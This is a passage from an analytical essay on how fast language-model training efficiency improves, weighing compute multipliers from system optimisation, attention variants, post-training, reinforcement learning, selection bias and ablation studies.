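The comment also compares Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had followed Kaplan's mistaken rule. The commenter thinks DeepMind had better methods that it had not published. Byrnes suspects the data, since Gopher's training collection held about 20 times more text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can separate the two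 explanations, but the older model was more efficient, and a single yearly rate for the whole field hides such differences between developers.

### System optimisation

Byrnes's system optimisations make the same calculation run faster on given hardware, so they save money that a multiplier in FLOP misses.

Engineers track this work through utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. Chips fall short of that speed because they sit idle waiting for data from memory or other chips. Larger clusters make this worse, since more chips have to exchange results at every training step and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

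FlashAttention reduces the time spent moving data to and from memory. Comparing the tokens of an 8,192-token text with one another gives a table of about 67 million scores. Each layer of a Transformer runs dozens of separate attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head makes its own table. Older software wrote these tables to the chip's main memory and read them back, which could take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through each table in blocks that fit into a small, very fast memory on the chip, keeps running totals, and never writes out the whole table.

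FlashAttention's overall speed-up is limited because attention is only part of the work. One commenter said it makes attention about 3× faster and noted that the rest of a Transformer already runs fairly efficiently. If attention takes a third of the running time, making it three times faster speeds up the whole run by only about 1.3×. The threefold gain that Byrnes cites for some complete training set-ups would require attention to have taken nearly all of the running time.

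Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, has an even clearer limit, since each number needs at least one bit. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to be moved and can roughly double the speed if the chip has circuits for 8-bit arithmetic. Older chips often lack them, so part of this gain comes from the hardware.

These limits give a rough upper bound on the gains from system optimisation. A developer at 39% utilisation could gain at most 2.6× by reaching 100%. Going from 16 bits to one could bring at most 16× if speed rose in proportion, though training at one bit would probably damage the model badly. Together these give about 41×, which progress at 3× a year would exceed in less than three and a half years. System optimisation therefore can't sustain the exponential, even on these very generous assumptions.

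Actual utilisation has changed much less than that. Besides the figures for 2019, 2022 and 2025 cited earlier, the comment on Byrnes's post gives 2024 figures of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips and 55% for MegaScale, a training system that ran on 12,000 chips. Over the six years, the highest figure is less than twice the lowest. These numbers are second-hand and come from different models and chips, and companies may be more likely to publish their utilisation when it is good. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with a large hidden improvement.

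Keeping utilisation steady on larger clusters is still an achievement. Meta's Llama 4 came close to the utilisation of Google's PaLM on more than five times as many chips, each of them faster. Without new engineering, utilisation might have fallen to half that, and Meta would have needed twice as many chips for the same run. An outsider would see more chips at about the same utilisation and attribute all the gains to compute growth.

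Byrnes's initial 20× for this kind of work and the comment's 2× can both be right. A team that starts with careless code on a fixed set of chips could perhaps speed it up 20×, and Byrnes now guesses that a 3× speedup might still be available many months later. The 2× compares well-engineered runs from different years, each on the hardware of its time.

Gundlach's 2026 essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also finds that these gains are small. From the falling cost of matching GPT-2, he estimates that improvements other than cheaper hardware and fewer operations cut the cost by a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024. He warns that the prices and training details behind this estimate could be off by a factor of four. In a public contest to train a small model quickly, these other improvements contributed only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. He thinks companies keep investing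 in such work mostly because it makes much larger models practical to train.

### Longer texts

Long context raises a similar problem, because methods that save memory can be essential without reducing the compute of a training run. A model's context is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The original Transformer could in principle handle context of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory needs leave the chips idle most of the time.

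Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, the head compares its query with the keys of the earlier tokens and combines their values, weighted by how well the keys match. A model that writes text one token at a time keeps the old keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. This store, called the key-value cache, dates from the first Transformer in 2017 and grows with the length of the text.

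GPT-3 had 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and for every token each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece. At two bytes per number, the store takes up about 4.7 megabytes per token. A text of 2,048 tokens needs almost 10 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens would need about 600. A single Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, gives each head its own queries but makes all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In the GPT-3 example, this cuts the store by a factor of 96, to about 6 gigabytes for the long text, but makes the model somewhat worse because the heads can no longer extract different information from the earlier text as freely. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, the same text would take about 50 gigabytes, and the model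 loses less quality than with multi-query attention.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs separate keys and values for every head from it. If each list had 512 numbers, storing them for the long text would take about 13 gigabytes. Byrnes describes the whole sequence of changes as recovering most of the quality lost with multi-query attention while keeping memory use low.

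Another obstacle is that long training texts are expensive and fairly scarce. YaRN is a method for extending a model's context after most of its training. It adjusts how the model encodes the positions of words so that a network trained on short texts works tolerably on long ones, and a short period of extra training then improves the result. In an example from the comment on Byrnes's post, developers extended the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 training steps.

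The benefit of these methods is hard to express as a compute multiplier because it differs between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model processes all positions of a text together, without building up the store token by token, so a smaller store mainly helps when people use the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes long attempts during training, so memory-saving attention makes the training itself much cheaper. In a 2026 experiment described below, each training step used 8,192 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens, or as many as 134 million tokens in total.

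Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek-V3's low training compute to latent attention, along with mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. But we can't tell from this 11-fold difference how much latent attention contributed. Llama 3.1-405B used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability, as noted earlier, and some of DeepSeek-V3's advantage came from distillation, since it learned partly from the outputs of an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model.

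### Post-training as an efficiency gain

Byrnes's last category contains the changes that users have probably noticed most. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human judgement with a program's check and teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

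Byrnes lists these changes as "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a small model with this training can match a much larger model without it, so the ratio of their training compute is a multiplier like any other. The commenter also doubted that anyone can separate algorithms from data here, since problems with checkable answers were of little use for training until someone invented a method for learning from them. Byrnes replied that he did not mean to belittle these changes, but he thinks they do not belong in the two exponentials he was criticising, since neither Ho and colleagues' rate nor Amodei's seems to count post-training.

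*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already calculated such multipliers. It reviewed techniques that improve a finished model and, without running experiments, estimated how much more pre-training compute would have given the same improvement. Where a published paper showed an improved model beating a larger ordinary one, it took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the multiplier is at least 20×.

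| Technique | Compute multiplier | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10× on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |
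| InstructGPT (instruction and preference training) | over 3,900× at following instructions, over 130× on some other tests, none on many | about 0.31% | unchanged |

The commenter is right that a multiplier can be calculated, but the InstructGPT row shows why Byrnes is reluctant. The multiplier for that one model ranges from none to several thousand, depending on the test. Extra pre-training usually helps with almost everything, while learning to use a calculator mostly improves a model's arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a rough guide to how much each technique matters.

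Two years later, Anson Ho and Arden Berg made a similar calculation for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9× as much. Across benchmarks and models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×, although the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute.

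Roughly half of that 10× comes from longer thinking rather than training. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a total of 10× is about 3× each. The gain from longer thinking uses extra compute every time someone uses the model, because extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially the previous model with reasoning training added, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

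The gains also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics benefited most, probably because a program can check the answers. Developers also prefer to build benchmarks from tasks with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gains of reasoning models.

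A single gain of 10× does not give a yearly rate. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found only one published rate for post-training gains, 3× a year, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

### How reinforcement learning scales

If reinforcement learning now drives much of the progress, it matters whether its gains continue as developers spend more compute on it. Researchers have proposed two formulas for a model's score R after reinforcement learning with compute C:

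R = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The other letters are fitted constants. In the first formula, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no upper limit. The second formula is an S-shaped curve that flattens at a maximum score A.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming, fitted the formulas to the first 200 training steps, and then continued to step 350, almost twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the early steps nearly perfectly. After step 200, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the first formula, while the other copy's gains began to level off and the first formula overestimated them. Predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming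 and planning.

Other studies don't settle which formula is right. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that favours the S-shaped curve, and Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which found steady gains per doubling of compute on the training tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same steady pattern over a much wider range of compute, but for agents that are not language models. Accurate extrapolation over a factor of two in compute is weak evidence of accuracy over a factor of 100, where the two formulas would give very different answers.

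The same experiments offer some evidence on whether reinforcement learning is an efficiency gain at all. If a model already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before reinforcement learning, training that raises the success rate mainly saves attempts. Cheng and colleagues compared models on a single attempt and on 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, the trained models usually did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 than the original model. This looks like a gain in efficiency with some loss in the range of problems the model can solve. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 from 34% to 51%.

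Training on mathematics also made models worse at some other tasks, and the tasks differed between Qwen and Google's Gemma. Reinforcement learning has a compute multiplier below 1 for these tasks. A single multiplier for all tasks would therefore depend heavily on the benchmark chosen, even more than the multiplier for training data does.

Ho shares Forethought's suspicion that reinforcement learning depends on scale. He thinks preference training and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought says this is hard to test because reinforcement learning is probably most valuable when it improves a model on tasks unlike those it trained on, and there is no agreed measure of that. Reinforcement learning also comes after many other training stages, and an experimenter would have to control for all of them.

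### Near the ceiling, or a long list of improvements

Byrnes is mainly interested in an older dispute unrelated to forecasting language models. One side, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, thinks that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other thinks there are a great many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. The dispute matters to Byrnes because, if the first side is right, the discovery of a new approach is more likely to lead to a sudden jump to very capable AI, since its developers could quickly make it efficient.

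In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017 and a large budget, could nearly match the best results of 2017 within three years. Byrnes does not go quite so far, because he allows that whole new approaches may be hard to discover.

He thinks the history of language models fits the first school better, because the core learning method improved by less than 10× in the eight years after the Transformer. But this conclusion depends a lot on how one classifies the Transformer. If it was a new approach, the modest gains since then suggest that researchers soon came close to its limits. If it was an improvement within language modelling, researchers had missed a change that cuts compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands at today's scale, and Christiano's students might have missed it too.

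The Kaplan mistake is also a problem for the first school. The best-funded developers divided their compute badly for two years, although finding a better split needed no new idea. Byrnes argues that the delay happened because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that developers can be far from the ceiling whenever their budgets have just grown.

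Some evidence also supports the long list. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their combined gain may still be small, since many of them may save only a few per cent or do the same job as another. The number of person-years behind them is also a poor guide to how long a small team would need if it knew what to look for.

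Byrnes considers language models weak evidence either way and mentions image recognition as a case he did not check. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44× gain in image recognition, which favours the second school because the networks they compared were all variations on the same basic design.

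## Whether historical data can separate time from compute

Hernandez and Brown could measure the 44× gain in image recognition because they trained the networks themselves and counted the operations. Most yearly rates for language models come instead from records of already released models. In those records, newer models usually used more compute, and the models with the most compute often came from the strongest developers, so the records may not contain enough information for a fitted formula to separate the effects of date, compute and developer.

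Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points a year while every developer uses exactly 4× more compute each year. The rise might come entirely from compute, entirely from better algorithms, or from any mixture of the two, and each explanation fits the data equally well. Only models that depart from the trend can help separate the two, such as a small model released late or a very large one released early. But developers may have chosen those sizes partly because of how good their methods were.

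### Whitfill's argument

This is the problem that Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises about Ho and colleagues' model, which treats the quality of algorithms as a function of the date alone. Taken literally, that would mean Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a model's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for their date. The effective amount of data becomes:

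D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀) + ε)

To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss. Taking logarithms then gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − ββ′(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β measures how quickly loss falls as data grow, and β′ is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers can observe the loss L, the amount of data D and the date Y, but not ε. If ε is related to D, a fit that omits ε gives the wrong β and therefore the wrong β′.

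The estimated rate of algorithmic progress could be too low or too high. The developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms, perhaps because good data engineering goes with other skills. Models trained on more data would then have lower losses for both reasons, but the fit would attribute the whole improvement to data. It would attribute too little to the date, making the estimated rate too low. The rate could instead be too high if developers with better algorithms use less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and has no reason to use more if it only wants to lead. The fit would then underestimate how useful data is. He thinks it is hard to know which case applies.

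His derivation also shows what determines the size of the error. In a large sample, the estimated rate is:

β′ − (β′ + g) × c / (V + c)

Here g is the growth rate of data, c is the covariance between ln D and ε, and V is the variance left in ln D after removing its trend over time. The error is larger if data grew quickly or if V is small, which happens when models from the same year all used similar amounts of data. For example, suppose the true rate is 0.45 and data grows about 2.7× a year, so that g = 1. If c is a quarter of V, the estimate is 0.45 − 1.45 × 0.2, or 0.16. If c is minus a quarter of V, the estimate is 0.45 + 1.45/3, or 0.93.

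Whitfill found almost the same numbers in a simulation that used the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate at 45% a year, invented values of ε, and ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation between ε and ln D. With a correlation of 0.5, the fit gave 16.5% a year, and with −0.5 it gave 93%. The results depend on his assumption about how much algorithms vary between developers, and he warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

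His only evidence on the direction of the error is a gap between two estimates of β. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, which rules out this kind of bias, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that his assumption of equal algorithms is clearly false and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

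The factor of nine is probably much too large, though. It would turn a halving time of eight months into one of six years, and shrink the 22,000× gain over nine years to about 3×. The Transformer alone gave a larger gain, even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest runs. Whitfill presents the factor as a first pass and notes that the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons.

One likely reason for the gap is the irreducible loss. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more training can remove, while Ho and colleagues' main version has no irreducible term, so its exponent describes the whole loss. In the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 has a loss of about 2.0, of which only 0.25 depends on the amount of data. Adding 1% more data therefore lowers the whole loss by about 0.035%, an exponent of 0.035. The yearly improvement in the whole loss shrinks in the same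 proportion, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two, hardly changes. The same calculation gives a higher exponent for smaller and older models, so the irreducible loss may not explain the entire gap. But it removes most of the reason to think that the rate is nine times too high. Whitfill's main point, that the bias could be substantial in either direction, still holds.

### Allowing for differences between developers

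Researchers can reduce the bias by estimating separately how good each developer is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. This is the MIT study that attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. Most of the models are variants of about 200 base models on a public leaderboard, so the data contain far fewer than 809 independent training runs. The team left out reasoning models because it had no record of the compute they use to answer questions. It fitted this formula:

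ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

In the formula, p is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. C is the model's training compute. The team estimated one value of δ for each of three periods, to capture progress that all developers shared, and one value of ν for each major developer. ε is the remainder for each model. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

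Dividing a shift in log-odds by 0.79 gives the logarithm of its compute multiplier. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress added 0.69, equivalent to 7.5× more compute, or roughly 3.5× a year. That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate, although the method and the benchmark are different. But the estimate for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, is already 0.70. All of the measured gain therefore came before mid-2024, though the estimates are uncertain enough that progress could still have been steady.

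The team also fitted the formula to smaller samples. Applying the same conversion to those coefficients gives very different rates:

| Sample | Number of models | Log-odds from 10× more compute | Multiplier from shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
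| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

As with the LLaMA families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a modest change in the effect of compute changes the multiplier a lot. For major developers' smaller models, the shared gain is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger multiplier for large models could reflect scale-dependent progress, or a benchmark that is too easy for the strongest models, which would also make compute look less useful for them. Mertens and colleagues tested directly whether compute became more useful over time. The estimated slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, as scale-dependent progress would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

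Differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. DeepSeek used compute 2.3× more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 61× more efficiently. Even after accounting for period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41× more efficient than one at the 10th. Some of these differences probably come from uncounted compute, since Microsoft's Phi models learned from text that larger models had written.

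At the frontier, compute has grown by far more than these multipliers. The best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, while compute rose about 5,000-fold. In the formula, the extra compute alone gives a gain of 2.9 units of log-odds, more than the actual gain of 2.5, and shared progress adds another 0.7. The predicted total is too high mainly because Llama 2 70B did much better than the formula predicts for its compute, while GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse.

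The factor of 5,000 relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times the figure Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest pre-training runs. If GPT-4.5 used less, it would look less inefficient and compute would explain less of the gain. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute had grown by only about 80×. Compute then accounts for 1.5 units and shared progress for 0.7, a ratio of about two to one instead of four to one.

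Mertens and colleagues also report much larger gains in efficiency below the frontier. The least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by nearly 8,000 when they included small ones. These figures are compatible with a shared gain of 7.5× because they track the most efficient model at each date, while the 7.5× measures progress across the whole field. The 50× reduction comes from comparing Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributed about 7.5× and Nvidia's advantage over Google about 10×, and the newer model also scored slightly higher.

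A shared gain of 7.5× leaves a factor of about 1,000 in the 8,000× figure for differences between developers and models. A record for lowest compute can fall even if the typical model doesn't improve, because every additional release is another chance to find an unusually efficient one. Distillation can lower the record further because the teacher's compute isn't counted. Over the data's two and a half years, 8,000× is about 36× a year, which lies between Scher's median and his weighted average for catch-up progress. He also calculated those from record-setting models, and none of these figures is a good estimate of how much the frontier recipe improves in a year.

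This study addresses only part of Whitfill's objection. It lets efficiency differ between developers but gives each one a single level for the whole period. If a company improved faster than its rivals, that would appear as a series of unusually good models. Developers also test methods in small runs and tend to give the most compute to those that work, so compute may be related to quality even among models from the same company and period.

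### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Time is easier to separate from compute when a developer releases a better model that used less compute, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025. Until then, each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100× more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released in February, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

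Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning methods made post-training more valuable. Most language models had used about 100× more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and training tasks than OpenAI had, so it did more post-training on a smaller model.

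Capabilities kept improving at about the earlier rate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-5 was almost exactly on that trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 15 points per year since GPT-5.

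If efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate, progress should continue without growth in compute, but more slowly. By the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability would have grown by about 0.3 units a year without that growth, instead of 0.55. GPT-5 was 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5, a gap that would take about 28× more compute to close with a fixed recipe. Efficiency gains of 6× a year would have provided only about 2.2× in the five months between the two releases.

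But GPT-4.5 is an awkward baseline because it was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, was only 0.14 units behind GPT-5, a gap equivalent to about 2.3×. A steady 6× a year would give about 1.7× over the same four months. A steady rate fits the gain between reasoning models reasonably well, but it fits the switch to reasoning models badly. Both comparisons use a value for compute that was measured on Meta's pre-trained models and may not suit reasoning models.

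Gundlach and colleagues' account predicts a sharper slowdown, because the Transformer's advantage over older architectures grows only with the size of training runs, so a smaller run should lose some of it. The episode is therefore evidence that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction cannot explain recent progress on their own. Reasoning training could still be another scale-dependent change, since OpenAI was increasing post-training compute even as the total fell. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months.

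A run with less compute can do better if its training data improve enough, so the episode fits Millidge's view best. Ho, who also favours this explanation, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. But outsiders cannot observe how good those data are. The data may simply have improved with time, as the algorithms do in Ho and colleagues' model, and attributing the gain to better data does not show how much the data contributed.

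Byrnes would probably count much of the switch to reasoning as a change other than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump in capability and a trend two to three times faster among reasoning models on three of its four measures. A one-off gain should have produced only the jump, followed by a return to the old trend. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

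Several kinds of compute are also missing from the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and the index does not adjust for it. Epoch AI points out that longer reasoning, more compute for answers and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months, so we cannot tell from the trend which of them mattered. The final training run is only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

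The episode doesn't show that extra pre-training had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used about 10× more pre-training compute than GPT-4, did as well as this trend predicted or better. It scored somewhat below the trend fitted by Mertens and colleagues, but they assumed a much larger training run. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so whether the model appears above or below the trend depends on the figure assumed.

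The test may also have ended. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026, about on the trend line. If Epoch AI was right about GPT-6's compute, that score does not show how fast models improve without larger training runs.

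### A design that would identify the rate

Whitfill suggests that one way around selection bias is to find something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms, then compare the resulting models. This is difficult because a shortage of compute can itself lead developers to improve their algorithms. A company waiting for a late delivery of chips could use the delay to improve its training recipe. US limits on chip exports probably affect algorithms too, because they give Chinese developers a reason to look for more efficient methods.

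The other way is an experiment in which researchers take one complete recipe from each year, including its data, and train it at the same several compute budgets, chosen in advance. Differences between budgets within a recipe would show the effect of compute, and differences between recipes at the same budget would show the effect of time. If the gap between recipes grew with the budget, progress would depend on scale, and a single yearly rate would not describe it. Training each recipe on data from different years, as Patel and Han did in small runs, would separate the effect of data from that of the rest of the recipe.

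Six yearly recipes at four budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, with three runs each, would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. Tuning each recipe and adding the crossed data would take several times more. The largest run would still be far smaller than a frontier training run, and the experiment would cover only pre-training unless researchers also ran each year's post-training on models big enough to benefit. To study frontier models, researchers would need developers to disclose how much compute they used for pre-training, post-training and writing synthetic data. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in a model such as GPT-5 came without more compute.

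## Whether small improvements to the Transformer add up

In an ablation, researchers set the compute themselves and change one part of the recipe at a time, so they don't have to separate the effects of time and compute. They can therefore test an assumption behind the steady exponential, that developers keep finding modest gains and that these gains multiply. Developers would need about six of Amodei's frequent 1.2× gains a year to reach 3×, or twelve if the gains lost half their value on a logarithmic scale when combined.

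### What each component contributes

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

The activation function is a nonlinear step in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. GeLU, the older choice, lets large positive numbers through and blocks most negative ones. SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of the input, so one copy controls how much of the other passes.

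Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so they do not grow or shrink out of control from layer to layer. The original Transformer normalised the output of each part of a layer, but newer models normalise the input instead, which makes training more stable. RMSNorm is a simpler version of the older LayerNorm that does not subtract the average.

Attention on its own ignores word order, so a Transformer needs a positional encoding. The original design added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

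The other two components control how the model learns. The optimiser turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters, and the learning-rate schedule varies the size of those changes during training.

| Component | Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | Sine waves to rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation | After each part to before it | 1.87× |
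| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Older schedules to cosine decay | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

Every change reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The figure for rotary encoding is uncertain, since one earlier study found 1.1× to 1.3×, and Gundlach and colleagues, whose texts were only 128 tokens long, expect the gain to depend on text length. They also note that RMSNorm and good schedules make training more reliable, which a compute multiplier does not measure.

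### Why the gains do not simply multiply

For the four components missing from the Retro Transformer, multiplying the savings from separate ablations predicts a saving of 3.55×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33×. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying predicts 21.7× and they measured 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. This gap comes from the four components, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is worth about 6× in either calculation.

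Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a recipe suit one another. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because the engine does not fit the other parts. Similarly, Adam improves Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used SGD or RMSProp.

A made-up example shows how this inflates the total. Suppose two changes save 1.1× each when added separately to the old recipe, but 2× together. Removing either one from the new recipe leaves a saving of 1.1×, so each change appears to save 2/1.1, or about 1.8×, in an ablation. Multiplying these gives 3.3× instead of the true 2×, because both ablations include the benefit of combining the changes.

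Changes can also overlap because they fix the same problem. Two methods for stabilising training might save 1.8× each when added alone but only 2× together. Multiplying the separate savings overstates the total if researchers measured each one by adding the change to an old recipe, as they often do when introducing a technique. Gundlach and colleagues only removed changes, so their result is evidence about parts that depend on one another, not about such overlap.

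The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The 1.33× figure comes from lines fitted to many runs, while individual runs give 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The fitted slopes also differ slightly, with an exponent of 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. If that difference were real, it would roughly double the modern version's advantage between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. But even 3.55× is only 1.24× a year from 2017 to 2023, the same yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for training recipes from 2019 to 2025.

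### Adding components to a basic model

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran the experiment in the other direction, adding techniques to a basic GPT-2-style model. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each version needed to match the basic model's final loss.

| Technique | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
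|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of these three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
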